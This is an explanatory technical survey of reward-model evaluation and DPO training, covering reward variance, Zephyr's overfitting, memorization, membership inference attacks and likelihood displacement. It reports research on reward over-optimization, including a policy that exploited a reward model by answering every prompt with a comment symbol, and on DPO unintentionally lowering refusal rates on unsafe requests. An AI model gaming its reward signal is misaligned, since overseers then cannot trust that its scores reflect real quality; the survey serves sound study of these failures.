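Model A ranks all six pairs correctly, while model B ranks five correctly because it scores poor responses above fair ones. But training with B initially raises the probability of good responses about 57 times as fast. The policy's average score is 0.987 under A and 0.235 under B, so a good response beats the average by only 0.0135 under A, compared with 0.765 under B. Nearly all of the range of A's scores separates garbled text from everything else, which doesn't help a policy that has already stopped writing garbled text.

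Reward variance measures this spread. It is the variance of the scores over the policy's own responses to a prompt, about 0.00004 for model A and 0.067 for model B. Razin and colleagues proved that the time $t$ needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount satisfies

$$t \;\ge\; c\,\big(\text{average reward variance at the start}\big)^{-1/3}$$

where $c$ depends on the size of the improvement, the KL penalty, the maximum length of a response and the network. The bound holds for the true reward as well as for the reward model's own score. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, the minimum time is ten times longer.

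They also proved that a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow at raising the true reward, while one that ranks almost every pair wrongly can be fast. The inaccurate model in the proof works because it gives one very good response a much higher score than all the others. This second result assumes that training can adjust each response's probability separately and that it uses exact gradients. Neither assumption is true of real language models.

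To test the theory on real models, Razin and colleagues used an existing reward model as the truth and relabeled the UltraFeedback dataset with it. They then trained five reward models on different mixtures of UltraFeedback's pairs and pairs written by the policy, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters. For a sixth, they took the true reward and squeezed its scores together without changing the ranking. They put all the scores on a common scale before comparing them:

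| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback's responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% from the policy | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% from the policy | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% from the policy | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% from the policy | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True ranking, squeezed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
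| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The perfectly accurate reward model, whose scores were squeezed close together, improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate models did. For the first couple of epochs, training on one of the imperfect reward models raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward itself. After one epoch, the increase in true reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback's responses. The average of variance and accuracy had the strongest correlation, at 0.94.

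The negative correlation with accuracy comes from a handful of reward models, including an artificial one that combines perfect accuracy with low variance. Razin and colleagues note that the relationship can differ for other reward models. Fast improvement doesn't guarantee a good final result. With longer training on the imperfect reward models, the true reward leveled off sooner and could fall.

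The table also shows a problem with choosing reward models by their accuracy on held-out comparisons. The model trained only on UltraFeedback's pairs was the most accurate of the five on UltraFeedback and the least accurate on the policy's own responses. A developer who tested only on held-out UltraFeedback pairs would have chosen it. In Razin and colleagues' experiments, reward models with this combination of accuracies trained policies poorly and tended to cause over-optimization.

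Overfitting widens margins and so raises the variance, but for this to help, extra epochs would have to widen the gaps between the policy's own responses more than other gaps. Widening every gap by the same factor isn't enough, because multiplying every score by ten has the same effect on the optimal policy as dividing the strength of the KL penalty by ten, and putting the scores on a common scale cancels it. Razin and colleagues varied the training data and not the number of epochs, so their experiment doesn't settle whether extra epochs widen the gaps unevenly in this way.

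### Choosing a reward model for a particular policy

Best-of-$n$ sampling depends only on how the reward model ranks responses, because it picks the highest-scoring one regardless of the margin. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is therefore always optimal for it. In reinforcement learning, the gaps between scores also matter, so accuracy benchmarks should predict best-of-$n$ results better than RLHF results.

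*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that, among top reward models, higher scores on the original RewardBench were associated with worse results after RLHF. Malik and colleagues built RewardBench 2 to be harder and to better predict how reward models perform in later use. It has 1,865 prompts, and for most of them a reward model must pick the one correct response out of four, so guessing gives 25%. Models score about 20 points lower on it than on the original. Its scores correlate strongly with best-of-$n$ results, but for reinforcement learning Malik and colleagues describe them only as a helpful signal.

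One part of the benchmark tests the spacing of scores with questions that have several correct answers, such as naming a color of the rainbow. A reward model does well if it scores every correct answer above every wrong one and the gap between correct and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the correct ones. A model that has memorized arbitrary choices between equally good answers could fail this test and still do well on ordinary comparisons. The model with the highest overall average, 84.1, scored 81.2 on this part, while two models with lower averages scored about 90.

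The best choice of reward model also depends on the policy. Malik and colleagues found that performance after RLHF can drop significantly if the reward model and the policy don't descend from the same base model, so the top reward model on a leaderboard may be a poor choice for a given policy. Differences in reward variance may be one reason, since the same reward model can give widely spread scores to one policy's responses and nearly identical scores to another's.

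Razin and colleagues tested this with several policies and four public reward models, whose scores on the original RewardBench ranged from 65.4 to 90.9. The reward model that produced the largest true improvement differed from policy to policy and was not always the most accurate. The reward model with the lowest benchmark score had the highest variance for every policy. Policies trained on it gained the most by its own scores, but their true reward did not rise to match because the reward model was inaccurate.

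## DPO models trained to perfect accuracy on their comparisons

DPO trains the language model directly on the labels, so any overfitting ends up in the model that people use. Zephyr is the best-known case in which such overfitting seemed to do no harm. Later experiments with long DPO runs have had mixed results.

### How Hugging Face trained Zephyr

In *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) trained a model without any human labels, starting from Mistral 7B, a pretrained model with 7 billion parameters. For SFT they used about 200,000 UltraChat dialogues written by GPT-3.5. For DPO they used UltraFeedback, which has 64,000 prompts with four responses each. Various language models wrote the responses, and GPT-4 scored them. For each prompt, Tunstall and colleagues used the highest-scoring response as the chosen one and a random one of the other three as the rejected one. Always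 picking the worst would have made the comparisons easier and less varied.

They updated all the model's weights, in batches of 32 comparisons, with a peak learning rate of 0.0000005 and a $\beta$ of 0.1. After one epoch of DPO, the model ranked its training comparisons perfectly, which they called strong overfitting. They then tried every combination of one to three epochs of SFT with one to three epochs of DPO. To their surprise, the best model had one epoch of SFT and three of DPO. They trained their released model the same way.

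GPT-4 judged the answers on both chat benchmarks. MT-Bench has 160 questions, and GPT-4 rates each answer from 1 to 10. AlpacaEval has 805 questions and reports a win rate, which is how often GPT-4 prefers the model's answer to one from text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model.

| Training | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| One epoch of DPO, no SFT | 4.76 | 30.76% |
| One epoch of SFT | 6.64 | 85.65% |
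| SFT, then more SFT on UltraFeedback's best responses | 6.19 | 78.54% |
| SFT, then one epoch of DPO | 7.00 | 86.07% |
| SFT, then three epochs of DPO (released model) | 7.34 | 90.60% |

Imitating UltraFeedback's best responses lowered both scores, while DPO, which also used the weaker responses, raised them. The useful information seems to lie in the contrast between better and worse responses. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes the same idea in a later family of open models. Imitating certain responses no longer helped, so the developers paired them with even worse ones and trained on the pairs with DPO.

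### What the model learned in each epoch

The model card for Hugging Face's *zephyr-7b-beta*, the released model, includes a log of the DPO run. These are six of its 58 entries:

| Epochs completed | Training loss | Validation loss | Average held-out margin | Held-out reward accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.21 | 0.554 | 0.496 | 1.51 | 80% |
| 0.98 | 0.497 | 0.529 | 1.42 | 83% |
| 1.03 | 0.092 | 0.537 | 2.02 | 78% |
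| 1.96 | 0.135 | 0.602 | 2.38 | 83% |
| 2.07 | 0.022 | 0.652 | 3.03 | 83% |
| 2.99 | 0.005 | 0.752 | 3.79 | 78% |

During the first epoch, every comparison is new to the model, so the training loss stays close to the validation loss. When the second epoch begins, the training loss drops from 0.50 to 0.09, which corresponds to a probability of about 91% for the recorded label. At that point, the model has trained on each comparison only once, often more than a thousand updates earlier.

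Validation loss was lowest about a fifth of the way through the first epoch and then rose by half. By the end it was higher than 0.693, the loss of a model that gives each response a 50% chance. The logged accuracies vary a lot and are all multiples of 1/64, probably because each covers few pairs, but average accuracy did not fall as the loss rose. It was 77% in the first epoch, 82% in the second and 81% in the third. The loss therefore rose because the margins grew, including those on pairs the model ranked wrongly.

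The log also gives a rough estimate of how much Zephyr memorized. The model ranked all of its training comparisons correctly but only about 80% of the held-out ones. Feldman defines a label as memorized if a model gets it right only because it trained on that label. Zephyr had memorized about one label in five by this definition.

### How far the benchmark scores support the claim

Tunstall and colleagues claimed only that overfitting did not harm performance on the two benchmarks, but the model seems to have kept improving after it had fitted every label. Going from one epoch to three added 0.34 points on MT-Bench and 4.5 percentage points on AlpacaEval.

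The MT-Bench evidence for this is weak. The nine models in the grid scored between 6.98 and 7.26. If all nine were equally good and each score had a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1, we would expect a range of about 0.3, close to the observed 0.28. The error could easily be that large, since the released model scored 7.34, at least 0.08 more than any model in the grid, including the one trained for the same number of epochs. The highest of nine noisy scores also tends to overstate how good that model is.

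The AlpacaEval difference is harder to explain by chance. With 805 questions, the standard errors are 1.2 points for the one-epoch model and 1.0 for the released one, so the difference is nearly three times its standard error. One epoch of DPO had raised the win rate by only 0.4 points over SFT, which is well within the error.

Even if the gain is real, it may come from more training rather than from repeating the data. The learning rate rises briefly, then falls linearly to zero at the end of the run. After one epoch, it has reached zero in a one-epoch run but is still at about three-quarters of its peak in a three-epoch run. The three-epoch model therefore got roughly three times as much training in total. Training for the same number of steps on new comparisons might have done as well or better, but Tunstall and colleagues did not test this.

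Another weakness is that GPT-4 both scored the responses in the training data and graded the finished model, so a model that had learned GPT-4's preferences would do well whether or not people shared them. No people rated the responses. Tunstall and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4 tends to favor models trained on its own outputs and long answers that may be wrong. One of their own examples contains an error in a detail the prompt didn't ask for. The prompt asks how much a startup will spend in its third year if it spends \$8,000 in the first and halves its spending each year. Zephyr correctly answers \$2,000, but then adds that the three-year total is \$12,000, when it is \$14,000.

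Memorizing the labels may also have done so little harm because GPT-4 both labeled the comparisons and evaluated the trained models. By GPT-4's standard, a label is wrong only if GPT-4 would have reversed it, and GPT-4 is fairly consistent. More of the labels would be wrong if they were compared with people's preferences.

In these experiments, further DPO training made the model worse when SFT had run for more than one epoch.

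### Other runs over several epochs

In *Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback*, Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to avoid a topic when its instructions forbid it. For example, a chatbot for applicants to British universities might have instructions not to discuss American ones. In each comparison, the rejected response mentioned the forbidden topic, and the chosen response was a rewritten version that didn't. The model avoided the topic in 65.6% of validation conversations before DPO, and in 80.2%, 81.2% and 82.8% after one, two and three epochs.

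Nearly all of the improvement came in the first epoch, but the later ones did no damage. This evidence is in some ways better than Zephyr's, because the validation conversations covered topics absent from training, and whether a response mentions a topic is largely a matter of fact. GPT-4 judged the responses and agreed with two of the paper's authors on 98.5% and 94.5% of a sample of 200, about as often as they agreed with each other. But the test measures one narrow behavior. A model could avoid forbidden topics more reliably while getting worse at other things, and Castricato and colleagues trained their final models for one epoch partly to keep them generally useful.

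*LatentCP-DPO* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which longer training clearly did harm. The researchers trained a model with half a billion parameters on human comparisons, after reversing 20% of the training labels at random, and repeated the run with eight random seeds. Between epochs 4 and 8, average training loss fell from 0.328 to 0.114, while test loss rose from 0.682 to 0.734. Test accuracy fell from 57.07% to 54.13%, so the model lost about two-fifths of its advantage over guessing.

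Here the model must have memorized wrong labels, because its training loss fell below 0.50, the lowest possible for a model that had learned the right answer for every pair but not which labels were reversed. With Liu and colleagues' own method, which trains against the worst case among a range of plausible preferences, test accuracy stayed near 57.4% over the same epochs. All the runs had the same share of reversed labels, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of noise from that of a small model or long training.

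Zephyr's benchmarks measured the quality of the model's own responses. The strongest evidence against Zephyr's result on that measure comes from *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026). In its experiments, DPO models' win rate against their starting model rose for the first few epochs and then dropped sharply. This happened with every base model tested, including models of Zephyr's size. With the paper's own method, a more conservative variant of DPO, the win rate rose and then leveled off.

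The results in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) lie between these extremes. The paper compares one and two epochs of training for several versions of DPO, using a 3-billion-parameter model and the UltraFeedback dataset, which was also used to train Zephyr. With a reward model as the judge, the second epoch raised the win rate of some versions slightly and lowered that of others. The highest win rate was 61.3% after one epoch and 59.5% after two.

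*Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation* (2025) tracked win rates, corrected for response length, over up to five epochs of training. A 1-billion-parameter model trained with MMPO, the paper's alternative to DPO, reached a win rate between 62% and 67% within two epochs, but by the fifth it had fallen to between 51% and 54%, barely better than the starting model. An 8-billion-parameter model still had a win rate of 63.4% after the fourth epoch.

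An average score can hide changes in what a model does well. *POET* (2025) used DPO to train a model that rewrites prompts for image generators. The average win rate rose for about one pass through the 60,000 training examples, then began to fall. The images continued to match their prompts better, but they became less attractive and lower in quality. The paper suggests that more data would help more than further passes through the same data.

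Developers of open models mostly stop DPO training early, but stopping after one epoch does not rule out memorization. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) lists the DPO settings it used for eight models with between 1 and 8 billion parameters, including OLMo 2 and a Llama model fine-tuned with the open Tulu recipe. Seven trained for one epoch and the eighth for two. Five of the eight used the same learning rate as Zephyr, which fit practically every training label after one epoch at that rate.

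### What may separate harmless runs from harmful ones

Researchers have deliberately varied only a few conditions in runs that last several epochs. The clearest case is the length of SFT in Tunstall and colleagues' grid, where longer DPO helped after one epoch of SFT but hurt after more than one. They don't explain why. Perhaps a model that has already memorized its SFT examples produces less varied responses for DPO to choose among, but no one seems to have tested this. The differences in the grid are also small enough that the pattern needs to be replicated.

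*Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation* varied $\beta$ and found that DPO's results depended heavily on it. With a smaller $\beta$, the model has to change more to fit the same label. To reach a margin of 5, the log-odds between the two responses must change by 50 if $\beta$ is 0.1, but by 10 if it is 0.5. Castricato and colleagues suggest that their later epochs may have made so little difference because they used a $\beta$ of 0.5, but this is a conjecture, since they tried no other value. A small $\beta$ doesn't always do harm. DPO's best win rate on the 8-billion-parameter model, 64.5%, came with a $\beta$ of 0.01.

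Values of $\beta$ are directly comparable only between recipes that use the same form of the loss. *When Data is the Algorithm* used a $\beta$ of 5 for most of its models, fifty times Zephyr's 0.1, but its loss divides each response's log-probability ratio by the response's length. For a 200-token response, that is equivalent to an ordinary $\beta$ of 0.025, which restrains the model less than Zephyr's did.

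Larger models may cope better with overfitting. MMPO's win rate collapsed on a 1-billion-parameter model but not on an 8-billion-parameter one, though the two results come from different epochs and the larger model's from a single value of $\beta$. The theory of benign overfitting also suggests that size should help, because larger models have more directions in which to fit a wrong label with little effect on other predictions. But size alone can't be enough, since DPO's win rate also dropped in models as large as Zephyr.

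Label noise is the most plausible explanation for why memorization harmed some runs and not others, but it is a conjecture. The harmless runs had fairly clean labels. Cleanlab flagged about 6% of the labels in UltraFeedback, and Castricato and colleagues used a program to remove pairs in which the chosen response still mentioned the forbidden topic or the rejected one didn't. The run with 20% reversed labels went badly. Testing the explanation would require runs that differ only in the share of reversed labels and continue for several epochs after the model has fitted every label. Noise can't explain everything, because a second epoch on UltraFeedback didn't reliably help the 3-billion-parameter model. If noise matters most, the wide quality gaps between paired responses in Olmo 3's data should make memorization safer, since judges rarely mislabel such pairs.

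The learning rate could matter because it limits how far the weights can move. At each step, Adam changes a weight by at most roughly the learning rate. Over Zephyr's 5,800 steps, with the rate averaging half its peak, no weight could move much more than 0.0015. Changes this small were enough to fit the labels but may have left most of the model's other abilities intact. None of these studies compares learning rates over several epochs, so this too is a conjecture.

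Many developers assume that adapters reduce overfitting. Tunstall and colleagues did not try adapters but expected similar results with them. Hugging Face trained an adapter version of the recipe, *zephyr 7b dpo qlora*, but its results don't show whether adapters reduce overfitting, because it also used ten times the learning rate, twice the batch size and a single epoch.

Another possible factor is whether the model wrote the responses in its training data. If it didn't, DPO changes the probabilities of text the model would rarely write, and the effect on its own responses is hard to predict. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* reports that its method's lead over two other cautious methods narrows when the responses come from the reference model, but that comparison covers only the remedies, not DPO itself. A harmless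 result doesn't require training on the model's own responses, since other models wrote the responses for both Zephyr and the Pink Elephants study.

### Why fitting a label is different from reciting a response

A model can fit a preference label without being able to recite the chosen response, because fitting the label only requires choosing correctly between two responses, while reciting requires producing hundreds of tokens in the right order. Suppose a chosen response has 200 tokens, and DPO raises the probability of each from 0.30 to 0.33 while leaving the rejected response unchanged. With $\beta = 0.1$, the margin is 1.9, so the model gives the recorded label a probability of 87%. The probability of writing the whole response rises from about $10^{-105}$ to $10^{-96}$, so the model will still practically never write it by chance.

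DPO can also fit labels while the chosen responses become less likely. In Zephyr's log, for example, the log-probability of the held-out chosen responses had fallen by an average of 45 by the end of training, and that of the rejected ones by 83. The log covers only held-out pairs, so the log-probability of chosen responses in the training data may have changed differently.

Pappu, Porter and colleagues (2024) measured recitation directly in *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion*. They gave models the beginning of a training example and checked whether the most likely continuation differed from the original by at most a tenth. Code is repetitive, and a good model can often guess the next line without having seen it, so they counted an example as memorized only if a model that had not trained on it failed to produce the same text. They also left out examples whose answers were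 very short or resembled something in the prompt.

Most of their tests used about 3,560 short Python programs, from which they removed a line for the model to fill in. They used the same programs in three ways:

| How the programs entered training | Model | Share recited |
|---|---|---|
| Examples to imitate | Gemini Nano-1 (1.8 billion parameters) | 17.6% |
| Labeled data for a reward model, followed by reinforcement learning | Gemini Nano-1 | 0.9% |
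| Preference data for IPO | Gemma 2B | 18.2% |
| Preference data for IPO | Gemma 7B | 19.5% |

IPO, an alternative to DPO that sets a finite target for each margin, led to about as much recitation as plain imitation did, so a finite target doesn't prevent a model from memorizing texts. The comparison with RLHF isn't exact because the two methods were used on different models, but that probably can't explain a twentyfold difference. Pappu and colleagues tested IPO but not DPO, so it's unclear how DPO would have done.

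The amount of recitation also depended on the data. A second set of programs contained invented file paths with people's names, to imitate private information. Models recited these paths in half of cases after imitation training, 0.6% after IPO, and none after RLHF.

The reward model in the RLHF test had fitted its labels well. It scored the good and bad examples from its training data clearly differently, while a reward model that had not trained on those examples barely distinguished them. The language model trained against it still reproduced almost none of the examples. It received only the prompts and a single score for each of its own attempts, so it could learn to reproduce an example only after writing something close to it.

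Weakening the KL penalty didn't change this. With a very small penalty, the language model learned to answer every prompt with "#", which begins a comment in Python. The programs all had positive labels, and 40% to 50% of their lines were comments, so the reward model had probably learned to favor comments in general. The language model over-optimized this crude rule and didn't memorize any particular text.

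But RLHF doesn't erase everything a model memorized earlier. Of 319 programs that a model could recite after SFT, it could still recite 43% to 47% after reinforcement learning, depending on the strength of the KL penalty. A strong penalty keeps the model close to its starting point, including what it had memorized.

### Telling which comparisons a model trained on

In a membership inference attack, someone tries to work out from a model's behavior whether a particular example was in its training set. The attack can succeed even if the model never recites its training data, which matters for privacy because comparisons often contain users' own messages. It can also be used to measure memorization of labels, since it can succeed only if the model behaves differently on pairs it was trained on.

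*Exposing Privacy Gaps* (Feng, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) compared DPO with RLHF based on PPO (proximal policy optimization), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. To test whether a pair of responses was in the training set, its attack divides each response's probability by its probability under the reference model, as DPO does, and subtracts the rejected response's ratio from the chosen one's. A high difference suggests that the pair was in the set. The paper measured the attack's success as the chance that a random training pair has a higher difference than a random unseen pair, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

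| Model | Stack Exchange, DPO | Stack Exchange, PPO | Movie reviews, DPO | Movie reviews, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (smallest) | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.77 | 0.55 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.93 | 0.52 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Open-LLaMA 7B | 0.91 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.93 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.51 |

On answers from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, the attack nearly always succeeded against DPO models and nearly always failed against PPO models. DPO's greater vulnerability did not come with better performance. With Mistral 7B, the PPO model's responses got a higher average reward (−0.77) than the DPO model's (−1.04), although a reward model's scores may favor PPO, which trains on such scores.

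The movie reviews show that DPO doesn't always memorize. The labels depended on whether a review was positive, which a large model can easily recognize. Mistral 7B ranked over 90% of pairs correctly after a fifth of an epoch. When a model can work out a label from the text, it gives seen and unseen pairs similar margins, so the attack can't tell them apart. Votes on Stack Exchange are much harder to predict, so the model had to memorize many of the labels to fit them. This may be why larger models leaked less on the movie reviews but not on Stack Exchange.

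Feng and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument that DPO leaks more, because it fits the responses in the dataset directly, while PPO trains on new ones. The argument leaves out the KL penalty and assumes that both methods reach their exact optimum, so the experiments are better evidence. Feng and colleagues tested only the finished language models. In RLHF, most of the memorized labels are probably in the reward model, so releasing it as well might reveal them.

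All of these models were trained with adapters, so adapters don't stop DPO from memorizing labels. Yang, Liu and Li (2026), in *Balancing Privacy, Utility, and Safety in LLM Alignment through Preference Optimization*, found the same after far less training. They trained a 2-billion-parameter model with a small adapter for only 100 DPO steps, using no more than about 100 different comparisons per run. A similar attack still scored 0.80 on average over three runs. Adding invented comparisons in which the chosen response withheld a private identifier lowered the score to about 0.6, but the reduction wasn't consistent across the kinds of comparison in the data.

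## How better scores on comparisons can produce worse responses

The DPO loss on a comparison depends only on the ratio of the two responses' probabilities under the model being trained, compared with the same ratio under the reference model. When people use the trained model, it usually writes a new response rather than either of those two, so training can lower the loss while making the model's own responses worse.

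Suppose a model starts by giving the chosen and the rejected response to a prompt a probability of 1% each. Two training runs could end like this:

| | Chosen | Rejected | All other responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1% | 1% | 98% |
| Run A | 3% | 0.6% | 96.4% |
| Run B | 0.1% | 0.02% | 99.88% |

In both runs, the chosen response ends up five times as probable as the rejected one. With $\beta = 0.1$, both runs have a margin of 0.16 and a loss of 0.616. But in run B both responses have become less likely, and the probability they lost has gone to responses that nobody compared. The loss does not depend on how good those responses are.

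*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) gives an extreme case. A prompt has three possible responses, and the dataset contains two contradictory labels, one preferring the first response to the second and the other preferring the second to the first. If the reference model gives these two responses equal probability, any model that also gives them equal probability minimizes the loss. One such model writes each of them half the time, while another almost always writes the third response, which no judge has seen. Real datasets cover a tiny share of all possible responses, so they allow far more solutions that favor unseen responses.

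### When the chosen response loses probability

Researchers had often noticed that chosen responses become less likely during DPO, as they did in Zephyr's log. Razin, Malladi and colleagues named this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) and asked where the probability goes. They call it benign if the probability goes to responses as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones.

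They began with the simplest possible case. They trained models to answer whether they agreed with a statement, using a single token, and then ran DPO on one prompt with one chosen and one rejected token. These are the largest drops during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts:

| Model | Preference | Probability of the chosen token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
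| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | other forms of Yes |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | another form of No, several forms of Yes |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | other forms of Yes |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | other forms of Sure, Maybe, No, Never |

The "other forms" differ only in capitalization or a leading space. In the third row, the chosen token nearly disappeared, but the notable replacements meant the same thing. In the second row, training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" made it more likely to answer "Yes".

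This happens because of how a model computes probabilities. It multiplies its internal state by each token's vector to get a score for that token, then converts the scores to probabilities. When responses are one token long, DPO pushes the internal state in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's vector.

Suppose that a single number represents how strongly each token expresses agreement: +1 for Yes, −1 for No and −2 for Never. No minus Never is then +1, so preferring No to Never pushes the state toward agreement. If the state moves by two units, the probabilities change as follows:

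| Token | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 10% | 86.4% |
| No | 85% | 13.5% |
| Never | 5% | 0.1% |

No was 17 times as likely as Never and is now 126 times as likely, so the loss has fallen, but the model now usually answers Yes. Real token vectors have thousands of components, and training changes them as well as the state. Still, the example shows that similar responses are risky because subtracting their vectors cancels what they share, and the shared part may be what the trainers wanted.

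For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a measure of similarity called the CHES score (centered hidden embedding similarity). Let $H^+$ be the sum of the model's internal states as it reads the chosen response, and $H^-$ the same sum for the rejected one. The score is

$$\text{CHES} = \langle H^+, H^-\rangle - \|H^+\|^2$$

The first term is large when the two sums are long and point the same way, and the second subtracts the chosen response's similarity to itself. A higher score predicts a larger drop in the chosen response's probability. The derivation treats internal states as freely adjustable, which they aren't in a real network, so Razin and colleagues tested the prediction. They trained models on groups of 512 UltraFeedback comparisons, with scores that differed between groups. Chosen responses gained probability in the groups with low scores and lost more of it as the scores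 rose. An earlier proposed measure of similarity, the number of edits needed to turn one response into the other, didn't predict the drop.

### How training on refusals reduced refusals

Likelihood displacement matters most when the chosen response is a refusal to do something harmful. Razin and colleagues took two models that already refused most unsafe requests, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and tried to make them refuse more often. Each model wrote two responses to every prompt in SORRY-Bench, a set of unsafe requests. A judge model labeled refusals as better than compliance, and a reward model chose between the two responses when both refused or both complied.

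Because the models already refused often, both responses were refusals for more than 70% of the prompts. After DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama. It fell by similar amounts on test prompts. The trainers didn't try to keep the models helpful, so this wasn't a trade-off between safety and helpfulness.

Refusals also fell when the model was trained only on pairs in which both responses complied, so pairs of two refusals weren't the only cause. Keeping only the 5% of comparisons with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised the refusal rate instead. Most of those comparisons paired a refusal with a compliant answer. Adding an SFT term, which directly rewards the model for making the chosen response likely, also raised the refusal rate, but by less.

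Discarding 95% of a dataset is drastic, although keeping up to 15% worked about as well. The experiment was also a hard case for DPO because the two responses in most comparisons didn't differ in the behavior it was meant to teach. Razin and colleagues note that DPO has improved many models' general performance, so displacement may often be harmless in that setting.

### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024) found in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* that chosen responses also lose probability because of how DPO pushes down rejected ones. When training lowers one token's probability, it lowers that token's score and raises the scores of all other tokens, each in proportion to its current probability, so the most likely of them gets the largest boost.

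The effect depends on how likely the rejected token was. In this example, training adjusts the scores directly and takes one large step against the rejected token:

| Token | Before (rejected token unlikely) | After | Before (rejected token likely) | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favorite | 70% | 80.3% | 40% | 57.2% |
| Second | 20% | 13.9% | 15% | 16.7% |
| Third | 9% | 5.6% | 5% | 5.0% |
| Rejected | 1% | 0.2% | 40% | 21.1% |

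When the rejected token was already unlikely, pushing it down freed less than one percentage point of probability. The most likely token still gained ten points, mostly from the second and third most likely tokens, which hadn't been rejected. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. When the rejected token was likely, the other tokens didn't lose any probability.

DPO usually trains on responses that people or other models wrote, which the model in training would rarely write itself. Rejected responses therefore tend to be unlikely from the start, which makes the squeezing strong. DPO also raises the chosen response's probability, but that may not be enough to compensate.

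Ren and Sutherland tested this on models with 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters by tracking the probabilities of many kinds of response, including paraphrases of the chosen and rejected ones. All of them became less likely during DPO. The probability of rejected paraphrases fell faster than that of chosen ones, so the models did learn something general from the labels. The lost probability shifted to the tokens that were most likely under the model at each position in the chosen response. The total log-probability of these tokens rose from −113 to −63 over eight epochs.

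A model that puts increasing probability on its most likely tokens may start repeating phrases, and those tokens reflect its behavior before DPO more than the judges' preferences. The probability of chosen responses also fell more after longer SFT, which may help explain why extra epochs of DPO hurt Zephyr when SFT had run for more than one epoch.

Their remedy was to train the model during SFT to imitate the rejected responses as well as the chosen ones, so that the rejected ones would no longer be unlikely when DPO began. Before DPO, this model was slightly worse than one with ordinary SFT, with a win rate of 47% against it. After four epochs of DPO, its win rate was 69% with ChatGPT as the judge and 60% with Claude. After six epochs, these had fallen to 67% and 54%.

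The squeezing effect suggests that DPO should work better on responses the model wrote itself, yet the refusal experiment used such responses and failed badly. Both findings can hold because training against a refusal the model already considers likely causes little squeezing, but the rejected refusal resembles the chosen one so closely that lowering its probability can also lower the chosen one's.

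### Disputes about the cause and the harm

Later papers disagree about what causes the squeezing effect. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) traces it to directions in which the loss curves steeply, where the push against rejected responses makes errors grow quickly. It proposes an optimizer that penalizes this curvature. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that process images as well as text, attributes the effect to rejected responses that are too easy to tell apart from chosen ones. The loss on such a pair is already small, but the push against the rejected response can remain disproportionately large. In this explanation, the problem is an unregulated gradient, not preference optimization itself. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) also softens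 the push against rejected responses.

If lowering the probability of some responses causes the problem, other training methods that do this should have similar problems. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends the analysis to GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a reinforcement learning method in which the model trains on its own new responses. The paper also proposes a score for finding harmful tokens before each update.

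There is also a good argument that a falling probability is often no problem at all. Developers commonly run SFT on the chosen responses before DPO, so those responses resemble samples from the reference model. The average change in their log-probability is then approximately

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right] = -\,\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta\big]$$

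The average log-probability of responses sampled from the reference model must fall whenever training changes the model's output probabilities, because a KL divergence is never negative. Suppose the reference model writes responses A and B half the time each, and both appear as chosen responses. If training makes the model write A 80% of the time and B 20%, their average log-probability falls by 0.22, even if A is much better than B.

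Rafailov and colleagues found that as the chosen responses lost probability, win rates first rose and fell only once the decline had passed a certain point. Some decline therefore seems to accompany improvement under this training recipe. The argument is weaker for models whose SFT used other data, and a drop from 0.85 to 0.01 in which the opposite answer replaces the chosen one is still harmful. To tell a harmless decline from a harmful one, developers have to look at what the model writes instead.

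### Why DPO rarely reverses a wrong ranking

Even without any displacement, DPO can lower its loss a great deal and leave the rejected response more probable than the chosen one. Chen and colleagues worked out exactly how far the loss on a pair must fall before the order changes. Divide the reference model's probability for the rejected response by its probability for the chosen one, and call the logarithm of the result the reference log-ratio, $c$. A positive $c$ means that the reference model ranks the pair wrongly. The theorem states that the trained model ranks it correctly if and only if

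$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(x,y_w,y_l) \le -\log\sigma(\beta c)$$

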